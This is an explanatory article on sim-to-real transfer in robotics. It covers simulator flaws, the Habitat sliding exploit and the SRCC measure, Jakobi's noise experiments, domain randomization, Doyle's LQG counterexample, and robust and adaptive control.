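# Sim-to-real transfer and domain randomization in robotics and control

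## What simulators leave out, and how robots fail because of it

Sim-to-real transfer means developing a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. A simulator is a program that holds a description of a robot and its surroundings (masses, shapes, joints, motors, cameras) and computes, in small time steps, how everything in it would move. Most of the trial and error happens in simulation because simulated robots cost little, fall over without breaking and run faster than real time, and a modern graphics processor can simulate thousands of them at once. Physical robots wear out, need people to set them back on their feet, and can hurt someone.

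This trial and error produces a policy, a rule that takes in the robot's observations and outputs an action, such as a target angle for each joint. The policy is usually a neural network, and the usual way to train it is reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward, a number that the program computes at every step and that goes up when the robot does the right thing. The policy begins with more or less random actions, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody specifies how to walk or grasp, so the algorithm searches for whatever behavior raises the reward, often over many millions of steps, and it searches only in the simulator.

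A simulator only approximates reality. Sometimes its errors make the physical robot slightly less accurate, and sometimes they make it shake violently or keep it from moving at all.

### Two gaps

A flaw in a simulator is different from a drop in a robot's performance, although people often use one name for both. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, defines them separately.

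The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its two main parts concern dynamics (how things move) and perception (what the sensors report):

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

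Here *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* is an action, *T* gives the probabilities of the next state, *O* gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in a given state, and *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The subscript *r* marks the real environment. The formula averages the disagreement between what the simulator predicts and what really happens, over the situations that come up in reality. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about a robot lying on its back without increasing the average, as long as the real robot never ends up in that position.

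The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, written π. It is the difference between how well that policy does in simulation and how well it does in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|, \qquad J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\Big]$$

*J* is the expected return, the total reward *R* over a run, with the discount factor γ making each later step count slightly less. The term *b* is the robot's running estimate of the state, which it builds from its observations because it never sees the state directly.

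Aljalbout and colleagues point out that no simulator can copy reality exactly, and that successful transfer does not require it. A policy depends on only some features of its environment, so errors in the others do not affect it. It may also tolerate some error in the features it does depend on. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, compared this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where the aim can be off by a meter and the shot still lands. Feedback also helps, because a robot that keeps measuring and correcting its own error will compensate for a good deal of error in the simulated friction. The survey also cites work on model-based control in which researchers tuned a simulated model's physical parameters for good control and beat a controller that used the most likely estimate of those parameters.

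A policy can have a small performance gap and still perform badly. A robot that lies still, for example, gets the same low return in simulation and in reality, so its gap is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing this gap, which, taken literally, would count the motionless robot as a success. Engineers want a high return in reality, and the gap matters because it shows how far they can trust the simulated return.

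### Where the physics goes missing

Most of the following list comes from the same survey. It follows the path a command takes from the policy to the motors and back through the sensors.

A policy typically outputs a target position or speed, which one or more low-level controllers convert into electrical signals for the motors. Manufacturers often keep the controllers' firmware closed, and it may contain filters, rate limits and protective logic that the simulator lacks. The robot's motion then differs from the one the policy commanded, and is sometimes unstable. The signals also pass through power electronics, which add hundreds of microseconds of latency, round commands to finite steps, and cap current and voltage. Fine movements are affected most, and near zero speed a joint may jitter or fail to respond to small commands.

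In most simulators, a motor's torque follows the command instantly and in exact proportion. Real motors lag because current takes time to build up and mass takes time to spin. Gears add backlash, the small free play a joint must cross whenever it reverses direction. As a result, fast movements come out late and jerky. One remedy is to learn a model of the motor from measurements, which the section on legged robots describes. Available torque also scales with battery voltage, which changes with temperature and age and sags under heavy load, so a robot has the least torque available when it accelerates hardest. Simulators rarely model any of this, and a policy trained at the limit of the simulated robot's strength can command torque that the real robot can't produce.

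Simulators also idealize the robot's body. They usually model links as perfectly rigid and joints as having no spring, but real links bend and vibrate under load, and real joints flex slightly. A policy trained on rigid bodies can behave unpredictably when the arm flexes or the object in the gripper is soft. Wear and heat also change the robot's stiffness, backlash and motor output over time, so a policy that worked when the robot was new can later perform worse or make it vibrate.

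Simulators have the most trouble with contact. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and two touching bodies can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To stay fast, simulators replace this with contact at single points, simplified friction rules, or stiff imaginary springs between bodies. As a result, grasps that hold in simulation can slip in reality. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, and a policy trained that way may send commands too weak to get the robot moving. A wrong mass or inertia has a milder effect, usually a movement that overshoots or falls short. Engineers can measure such values and correct the simulator, as described in the section on fitting the simulator to the real robot.

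Sensors also introduce errors. A typical simulated sensor returns the true value plus Gaussian noise, with each error drawn independently from a bell curve of fixed width. A real depth camera becomes less precise with distance, loses data at the edges of objects, and responds differently to different surfaces. Real sensor errors also persist from one moment to the next and change with motion, temperature and light. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, showed that groups of sensors on a robot can err together, and that transfer improved when the simulation mixed this shared noise with independent noise. Shared noise would matter because a policy can average out independent errors across several sensors, but not errors that all go in the same direction.

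Finally, simulators leave out communication faults and the safety measures added to real robots. Messages arrive late or not at all, and many robots gradually stop after losing too many packets. Engineers also set virtual walls that the robot may not cross. A policy trained without these interventions has not learned how to respond when one overrides its commands.

Several of these problems can occur together in a deployment. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, sent Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, around a university floor to look for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. It found the target in 30 of 66 trials, a success rate of 0.455, compared with a published 0.539 in simulation. An operator twice had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through glass. The depth camera was usable only to 3 meters, compared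 with 5 in simulation. In early tests, motion blur and image distortion made the vision software miss objects as large as wheelie bins until the team lowered the software's confidence thresholds. The difference of 8.4 percentage points does not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality, because the simulated benchmark used other buildings and six kinds of large or medium-sized object, while the real test used eleven kinds, including a whiteboard marker that the robot never found.

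### A delay of 40 milliseconds

Delay deserves a worked example, since a few hundredths of a second sound harmless. Suppose a controller has to drive an error *x* to zero, where *x* might be the distance between a joint's position and its target. The simplest policy moves the joint back at a speed proportional to the error:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t)$$

The constant gain *k* sets how hard the controller corrects, and the error shrinks as $e^{-kt}$. With *k* = 50 per second, 95% of the error is gone after 60 milliseconds. In this simulator, a higher gain always removes the error faster, so no gain is too high.

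Now let each measurement reach the controller late, by a time τ:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The controller is correcting an error that has since changed. To find where this becomes dangerous, look for the borderline case in which the joint swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking, $x = \cos\omega t$. Putting that into the equation gives

$$-\omega \sin \omega t = -k\cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$$

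The two sides are equal at every moment only if ω = *k* and the delay turns the cosine into a sine, which first happens at ωτ = π/2, a quarter of a cycle. The borderline is therefore *k*τ = π/2, or about 1.57. Disturbances die out below this value and grow above it.

For *k* = 50, the longest tolerable delay is about 31 milliseconds. If the real robot has a delay of 40 milliseconds, then *k*τ = 2 and the joint is unstable, even though the policy was excellent in simulation. The joint swings with a period of about 0.15 seconds, and each swing is 1.9 times as large as the one before. The error would grow about 75-fold in one second if the motors did not hit their limits first.

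With a gain of 20 and the same 40 milliseconds of delay, *k*τ = 0.8 and the joint settles. The same simulator flaw can therefore make one policy fail and barely affect another, so the performance gap always depends on both the policy and the simulator. The safe policy also looks worse in the delay-free simulator, where it takes 150 milliseconds to do what the policy with a gain of 50 does in 60. An algorithm that rewards speed will pick a gain of 50 over 20, and a gain of 500 over either.

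### Learning algorithms find the errors

That preference is general, because a learning algorithm keeps whatever scores well, whether it is a good technique or a bug in the physics. If exploiting a simulator error raises the score, enough search will tend to find it. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, for example, discovered that they could surf on top of obstacles. That study stayed entirely in simulation, but such exploits are a more serious problem when someone plans to build the robot.

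In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found a case of this in Habitat and measured its effect. Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings, and it had hosted a public competition in 2019. The robot had to reach a point given by its coordinates, moving in steps of a quarter of a meter. Researchers score this task by success rate and by SPL, "success weighted by path length". A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken.

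When a virtual robot in Habitat hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as video game characters do because sliding feels smooth to players. A real robot with bump sensors stops when it touches something. The agents in Habitat learned to drive into obstacles at an angle and slide around them. Sliding also improved their scores, because Habitat measured each step as the straight line between its start and end, and after a slide that line could run through the wall. Some agents therefore recorded paths shorter than the shortest possible path.

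To see how much the simulated scores were worth, Kadian and colleagues scanned a room of 6.5 by 10 meters in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, loaded the scans into Habitat, and ran nine trained agents through the same routes in both places. There were 810 runs in all, half of them on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, which took 40.5 hours. They then computed what they named the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation over a set of policies:

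$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the score of policy *i* in simulation, $y_i$ is its score in reality, and the bars mark averages. A value near 1 means that a policy that does better in the simulator can be expected to do better on the robot. Near 0, the simulator is no help in choosing between policies.

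Under the competition's settings, the coefficient for success was 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The coefficient for SPL was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order in reality. With sliding switched off and no simulated motor noise, the coefficients rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, with 5 pairs out of order.

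These last numbers should be discounted somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings by trying 22 combinations and keeping the one with the highest correlation, on the same nine agents and in the same room. The numbers show that a simulator can be tuned to match real results, but not that the match would hold for a tenth agent. The best noise level was zero, which the team took as a sign that its noise model did not resemble the real robot's noise.

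The sliding agents also didn't all do badly on the robot, although the paper describes disastrous failure. Among the agents that used only a color camera, the one trained with sliding reached an SPL of 0.61 in reality, and the two trained without it reached 0.33 and 0.44. (The training runs also differed in simulated motor noise, so sliding may not be the cause.) The exploit is clearer in cluttered spaces. In scans of furnished buildings, the three agents trained with sliding had SPL scores between 0.56 and 0.66 with sliding on, and between 0.32 and 0.36 with it off. The error certainly damaged the measurement, because nobody could have told from the success rates under the competition's settings which agents were good.

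Sliding is still in use even though its problems are known. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found it still on by default in Habitat and still on in the code behind some strong published results on image goal navigation, where an agent has to find the place shown in a photograph. One such design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding on, but in only 31.7% when trained and tested with it off. Part of the drop occurs because the task is harder without sliding, as the agent gets stuck and has to turn itself free. But an agent whose vision network had been pretrained to judge relative position dropped much less, from 90.5% to 81.7%, so sliding had hidden a weakness in the first design.

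SRCC is expensive, because someone has to run a whole set of policies on hardware. It also ignores any loss that all policies share: if each of them drops by 30 points on the robot, the correlation is still perfect. Offline replay error is a cheaper measure, and it looks at the simulator directly. An engineer records one run on the real robot, feeds the recorded actions into the simulator from the same starting state, and compares the two trajectories:

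$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

The replay is open-loop, so the actions stay fixed and nothing corrects the simulated robot when it drifts. A large error strongly suggests a large reality gap, but a small error is weaker evidence of a small gap, because the log covers only the states that the recorded run visited. For example, if the robot never touched a wall during that run, replaying its log in Habitat would not have exposed the sliding.

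### Small wheeled robots and the right amount of noise

Long before Habitat, researchers at the University of Sussex had tested the gap on a robot that would fit in a coffee cup. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had called it a near certainty that programs that worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, put this to the test in 1995. (The title also shows that the phrase "reality gap" is older than 2010, the date to which Muratore and colleagues trace it.)

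Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 centimeters across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects and to light. They measured its sensors and motors, fitted equations to the measurements, and used the equations to build a simulation. They used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program starts with a population of random neural networks, scores each one on the task, and fills the next generation with altered copies and combinations of the better ones. The same danger applies, because evolution also keeps whatever scores well.

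The networks had to learn either to drive around a small arena without hitting anything or to drive toward a desk lamp. For each task, the team evolved controllers under three levels of simulated noise: none, the level they had observed on the real robot, and double that level. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the controllers onto the Khepera and gave each one two scores out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely its real behavior matched.

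| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | as observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | as observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with realistic noise had the highest average score in every column. The scores are only rough evidence, because the experimenters judged them by eye and individual runs overlapped a good deal. One light-seeker evolved without noise scored 8 for its match with reality, while two evolved with realistic noise scored 6. Two of the failures are more instructive than the averages.

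One controller had evolved to avoid obstacles in a simulation without noise, where the same situation always produced the same response. The simulated robot turned exactly ninety degrees at each wall, circled the arena indefinitely and scored well. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, so the errors added up and the robot left its circuit. It then ran into things because its network took no account of one side of its body.

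The other failure came from too much noise in the simulation. This light-seeker used two sensors, one on each side, placed so that both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp, and their readings were then too weak to drive it forward. The controller had evolved to rely on the simulation's doubled noise, which kept pushing both readings over the threshold together and so moved the robot forward. The real Khepera's sensors were less noisy, so this rarely happened. The robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

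In his 1997 paper, Jakobi concluded from that second case that extra noise had failed as a safeguard because it was the same in every trial, and a controller can come to rely on anything consistent in a simulation. His remedy was to change the simulation between trials as well as adding noise during them. He divided a simulation into the few interactions that the task needs, which should roughly match reality, and everything else, which is filler. The filler should vary so much from one trial to the next that any controller relying on it eventually fails. The needed interactions should vary too, but only by about as much as the builder thinks the model might be wrong. Jakobi argued that a controller that does well across all those trials will transfer no matter how crude the simulation is.

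Jakobi then built some very crude simulations. In the first experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction had to turn toward the side where the light had been. Instead of modeling the junction, the program let the virtual robot drive a certain distance along an endless corridor, then rotated it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of another. To the robot's short-range sensors, this was nearly the same as arriving at a junction, except that there was a solid wall behind it where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall meaningless. They were maximal in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The corridor widths, the length of the lit section, the wheels' pull to one side and the response of the infrared sensors also changed from trial to trial. The program consisted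 of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

Evolution took around four hours on a workstation of the time. Jakobi estimated that the same process would have taken more than 17 months of continuous running on a physical robot. He then ran one evolved network through 60 consecutive trials on a real Khepera, and it made the correct turn in all 60. Twenty of the trials were in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in the simulation, where widths ranged from 13 to 23 centimeters.

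Jakobi's second robot carried a camera and had to steer toward a white triangle rather than a white square, under lamps that flashed on and off at different rates. In earlier work, controllers evolved directly on that robot had been about 80% reliable in steady light and had failed completely under the flashing lamps. In Jakobi's simulation, a point on a dark wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13 and a point on a white shape either 14 or 15. The pattern within those ranges changed between trials, and the floor and ceiling could look like anything. The simulation did not model the lamps, yet he reports extremely robust behavior on the real robot. When he first tried the earlier type of network in this simulation, repeated runs produced no working controller, and he had to change the network's design. Variation rules out fragile solutions, but enough of it may also leave no solution that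 the search can find.

The method also relies on its builder to decide which interactions the task needs and to spot all the filler, which Jakobi admits can be hard to notice. Two toy tasks do not establish that the method works for a machine with dozens of joints and with contacts that nobody can specify.

### Averaging over many simulators

Two decades on, roboticists do much the same with reinforcement learning and call it domain randomization: training one policy across many simulators whose properties are drawn at random. Muratore and colleagues write the objective as

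$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, and ξ is a list of simulator properties, such as masses, friction coefficients, delays or wall color. The program draws ξ from the distribution $p(\xi)$. The function $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return in a simulator with properties ξ. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $J$ for one fixed ξ, while domain randomization maximizes the average of $J$ over ξ drawn from $p(\xi)$.

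The program usually draws a new ξ at the start of each training episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Muratore and colleagues remark that this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification, but changing ξ at every time step would be awkward. If the sizes of stacked cubes kept changing, the cubes would repeatedly lose contact or overlap, and the policy would train on motion caused only by the randomization.

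In the delayed-joint example, suppose τ varies uniformly between 0 and 40 milliseconds. A gain of 50 is then unstable in every simulator with a delay above 31 milliseconds, which is about a fifth of them, and in those the error grows until the episode ends. These losses outweigh the few hundredths of a second that a high gain saves elsewhere, so the objective favors a lower gain, as an engineer would hope. But because the objective is an average, a policy can still score well while failing badly in a few rare cases, which the older engineering tradition of designing for the worst case would not allow. The result also depends on $p(\xi)$. If the designer had assumed that delays never exceed 20 milliseconds, the gain of 50 would have been stable in every simulator the program drew, and it would still have failed on the robot.

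## Robust control and Doyle's 1978 counterexample

Domain randomization guards against errors in the model, but it doesn't tell an engineer how large an error the policy will survive. Control theory can calculate that for simple systems, and its most famous result on the subject is bad news. In 1978 John Doyle, doing work for Honeywell, published a note of barely two pages in which a controller is optimal for its model and still fails on a system that differs from the model by almost nothing. ("Controller" is this field's word for a policy, and the "plant" is the system under control.)

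### The regulator with guaranteed margins

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the standard problem of optimal control. The plant follows linear equations, and the controller has to minimize a quadratic cost:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt$$

The state *x* is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and *u* is the list of commands. *A* and *B* form the nominal model, the single best guess at how the plant behaves. The designer chooses *Q* to weight errors and *R* to weight effort. The optimal controller multiplies the state by fixed gains, *u* = −*Lx*, where *L* comes from solving a matrix equation. The smallest example is the joint from the previous section without its delay. Its equation is *x*′ = *u*, and the gain that minimizes *x*² + *ru*² over time is *k* = 1/√*r*, so a gain of 50 is optimal when *r* = 0.0004.

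LQR controllers tolerate large errors in the modeled strength of the motors. The loop stays stable if the real motors are half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger. It also stays stable with a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. Hurak's *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains these margins with a Nyquist plot, which draws the loop's response to sine waves of every frequency as a curve in the complex plane. A loop is on the edge of instability when the curve touches −1, because a wave at that frequency then returns from its trip around the loop upside down and at the same size. The LQR curve always stays at least 1 away from that point. Any crossing of the negative real axis is therefore at −2 or beyond, and it can reach −1 only if weaker motors shrink the curve to half its size or less.

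The guarantee requires positive weights and no cross-terms between state and command in the cost, according to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*. It covers errors at the plant's input, but not necessarily errors elsewhere. Holmberg, in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*, recounts an example in which variations of the plant itself leave an LQR controller with an arbitrarily small margin. The same phase margin also allows less delay in a faster loop. The joint with a gain of 50 has a phase margin of 90 degrees, which is better than the guarantee, but a delay of 31 milliseconds eliminates it.

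### Doyle's example

LQR assumes that the controller can measure the whole state, but usually it can measure only part of it, and its sensors are noisy. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control therefore adds a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and keeps correcting its estimate of the state from the measurements. By a theorem called the separation principle, the engineer can design the best filter and the best LQR gains separately, then connect them to get the optimal controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that LQR's guaranteed margins do not carry over to LQG.

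His plant has two states and one motor, and the controller measures only the first state:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here *w* is a random disturbance, *v* is sensor noise, and *m* is the strength of the motor. The model has *m* = 1, and the question is how far the real *m* can be from 1.

Doyle charged *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² for errors and *u*² for effort. The optimal command is then *u* = −*f*(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the measured and the predicted *y*. With σ for the strength of the disturbance, the gains come out as

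$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Two states and two estimates make a system with four variables, and its stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. All of the polynomial's coefficients have to be positive, or the system is unstable. Only the last two contain *m*:

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)\,df > 0, \qquad 1+(1-m)\,df > 0$$

The second condition requires *m* to be smaller than 1 + 1/(*df*). Choosing a large *q* and assuming a large σ can make *f* and *d* arbitrarily large, which shrinks the permitted error toward zero. Tu (2017) works through the case *f* = *d* = 10,000, where a motor one part in a million too strong makes the loop unstable. The actual limit, from the formula, is one part in a hundred million. Tu also shows that if the controller could measure both states, the same feedback gain would keep the loop stable for any *m* from 0.0004 upward.

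The problem comes from the filter's model, which it uses to predict the effect of each command. If the motor is slightly stronger than the model assumes, the prediction is off by (*m* − 1)*u*. The large *f* makes *u* large, and the large *d* turns the resulting discrepancy into a large correction to the estimate, which determines the next command. The error in *m* is therefore multiplied by both gains, which gives the term (1 − *m*)*df*.

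Gains of 10,000 are extreme, but this example is fragile at lower gains too. Neither *f* nor *d* can be less than 4, so a motor 6.25% too strong always destabilizes the loop. Doyle also noted that engineers' folklore recommended raising the assumed disturbance to make a design less sensitive, but here that makes it more sensitive. He suggested designing the filter for particular kinds of fictitious noise, and for plants like this one, adding noise where the motor acts does restore the margins. An LQG controller can therefore be robust, but its optimality doesn't guarantee this, so the engineer has to check each design.

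Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model Free RL*, extended Doyle's example to reinforcement learning with partial observations. They point out that a policy trained on simulated data relies on a model, the simulator, even though such methods are called model-free.

### Designing for a set of plants

Robust control starts from a set of possible plants and looks for one controller that is stable on all of them. The usual way to describe the set is to take the nominal model and attach an unknown block Δ, about which the engineer assumes only a maximum size. The size is the block's gain, the most it can amplify a signal at any frequency. Everything else in the loop goes into a second block, *M*. If both blocks are stable by themselves, the small-gain condition for the loop they form is

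$$\|M\|_\infty\,\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1$$

Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by less than 1, so the echoes add up to something finite.

In the delayed joint, a delay τ changes the signal at frequency ω by a relative error of $e^{-i\omega\tau}-1$, whose size is at most ωτ. The rest of the loop has gain $k/\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}$, and the product of the two always stays below *k*τ. By the condition, any gain up to 20 per second is therefore safe for delays up to 50 milliseconds. The true limit is about 31, from the formula *k*τ < π/2 in the previous section. A closer bound on the size of the error raises the guaranteed limit to between 29 and 30. The small gap remains because the condition covers every error of that size, including errors that no delay could produce.

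To get a controller that tolerates the largest possible Δ, the engineer solves the H-infinity problem:

$$\min_K\ \max_{w\neq 0}\ \frac{\|z\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

Here *w* represents the disturbances, *z* represents the errors and commands that should stay small, and the norms measure each signal's total energy. The problem is a game in which the designer picks the controller *K* and an opponent then picks the worst disturbance. If the value of the game is γ, the small-gain condition gives stability for every Δ that feeds *z* back into *w* with a gain below 1/γ.

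Δ can represent two kinds of uncertainty. An uncertain parameter is an unknown number in a known equation, such as the mass of an object in the gripper. Unmodeled dynamics are behavior for which the equation has no term. For example, if a real arm flexes but its model is rigid, no choice of mass or friction in the model can reproduce the resulting vibration. Robust control can still cover the vibration by giving Δ a size limit that grows with frequency, since models tend to be accurate for slow movements and inaccurate for fast ones. Domain randomization varies the parameters that the simulator has, so it handles uncertain parameters directly. It covers unmodeled dynamics only when the variation happens to produce similar effects or is chosen to imitate them.

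How much error a control loop tolerates also depends on how the errors combine. In a two-channel example from Ben Recht's *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the loop tolerates relative errors up to a size of 2 if the same error affects both channels, but only up to 0.004 if an error can also leak from one channel into the other. A program that randomizes the strength of each motor won't test leaks between motors unless someone adds a parameter for them. With the structured singular value, which Doyle introduced, engineers can compute the tolerance for whichever pattern of errors they consider plausible.

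Engineers can also estimate the set from data. In the procedure from *Coarse-ID Control* (Recht, 2018), they excite the plant with a little random noise, fit *A* and *B*, estimate how wrong the fit might be, and compute a controller that stabilizes every model within that error. The stability guarantee holds as long as the true plant is in the set.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

Adaptive control instead changes the gains while the plant is running. By 1980 theorists had proved that several such schemes were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure exactly, including its relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between command and response. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when the plant has slightly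 more dynamics than the designer modeled.

Their controller had two adjustable gains and assumed a plant with a single lag. The simulated plant also had fast, heavily damped dynamics that die out within a few tenths of a second. Raising the feedback gain never destabilizes the assumed plant, but by their equations the simulated plant becomes unstable above a gain of about 17. The gain started at 0.65, and the loop would have been stable if it had stayed there.

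The update rule changes each gain at a rate given by the tracking error times a measured signal. When a disturbance puts the same ripple into both, their product has a nonzero average, which the rule keeps adding to the gain. With a constant target and a sinusoidal disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while the feedback gain drifted until the loop went unstable. Every disturbance frequency tested had this effect, and so did a constant disturbance. Smaller disturbances took longer to destabilize the loop, with the time to failure growing as the inverse square of the disturbance's size. The loop also went unstable with no disturbance when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response is inverted. A slightly larger target oscillation at 8 radians per second did not destabilize it.

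Karl Johan Åström, a founder of the field, blamed the data in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant target carries only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so the gains could drift along a curve of equally good values until they reached a region where the unmodeled part of the plant mattered. A strong, low-frequency target signal would determine both gains. Where the engineer can't choose the target, the controller can add small test movements or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data." Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such signals help but warned that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modeling errors.

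Usable robustness margins for adaptive control took decades to develop. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a projection algorithm, which stops the adaptive parameters at a preset boundary, and prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* also offers a solution with a modified update law. Both results require the controller to measure every state, an assumption Doyle had removed from LQR. Today's legged robots adapt using a trained network, as a later section describes.

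### Worst case, average case, and the tail

In the notation of the previous section, the robust objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J(\theta,\xi)$$

where domain randomization would have the average over ξ in place of the minimum. In reinforcement learning the worst case appears in two main forms. A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of possible ones, and the value of a state assumes the worst member:

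$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big]$$

The usual version takes the worst case separately at every step, so the floor's friction could change from one moment to the next. This is more pessimistic than assuming that the friction is unknown but fixed. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second policy that pushes the robot, within a force limit, and is rewarded when the robot does badly. This method scales to neural networks, but it protects only against the attacks that the adversary finds.

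If a joint's delay can be anything up to 50 milliseconds, the worst-case rule excludes every gain above 31 per second, however rare the long delays are. Choosing the gain with the best average score can give a gain above that limit. Suppose 99% of episodes have no delay and 1% have a delay of 50 milliseconds. Each episode lasts one second, and its score is 1 minus the time, in seconds, until the error stays within 5% of its starting value, or 0 if the joint never settles.

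| | Gain 20 | Gain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (99% of episodes) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Delay of 50 ms (1%) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Worst case | 0.54 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The gain of 50 has the best average score, even though it loses control of the joint in one episode out of a hundred. This is because the score has a floor. An unstable joint lowers it by at most 0.94 points, however violently the joint swings, which is less than the total from gaining 0.09 points in each of the other 99 episodes. The last row is the tail average, also called conditional value at risk, which averages only over the worst fraction of cases. It lies between the other two objectives. Once the tail includes more than about 7% of episodes, the gain of 50 also has the best tail average.

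LQR cost is unbounded. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that a controller's average cost is infinite if it is unstable on any part of the distribution with nonzero probability. Minimizing the average therefore requires a controller that stabilizes practically every plant in the distribution, much as robust control does. Robot learning loses this protection because it mostly uses short episodes and limited penalties.

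### What theory says about randomizing

Fujinami and colleagues compared three ways to design an LQR controller from *N* experiments on an unknown plant. Certainty equivalence treats the fitted model as true. Robust control minimizes the worst-case loss over a region that probably contains the true plant, and domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the same region. Trusting the fitted model can leave the true plant unstable. In a one-dimensional example, the true plant multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimate is 1.01. When control effort is heavily penalized, the optimal controller for the estimate subtracts only 0.0424 times the state, so the real state still grows by 0.76% per step.

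With enough data, the excess cost of all three methods falls as 1/*N*. Certainty equivalence and randomization reach the best possible rate. The bound for robust control is looser, and the team conjectures that this reflects real conservatism in the method. With little data, robust control can provably do better than certainty equivalence. In simulations of a three-state plant, randomization found stable controllers from fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed, and later converged faster than robust control. The team could not prove randomization's advantage with little data. The analysis also assumes that the plant has the same form as the model, which leaves out unmodeled dynamics, and the team lists that as an open question.

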